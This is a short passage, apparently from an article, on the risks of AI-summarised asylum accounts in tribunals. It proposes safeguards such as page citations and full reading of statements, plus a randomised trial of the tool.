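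An asylum seeker's account may by then have been summarised by AI twice, since Home Office caseworkers also use AI to condense interviews. Judges could reduce the risk by having the software cite a page for every point and by reading the appellant's own statement in full before opening the summary, though this would use some of the time the tool saves. The tribunal could test the tool by giving it to a random half of its judges, then comparing the two groups' hours and how often the Upper Tribunal overturns their decisions.
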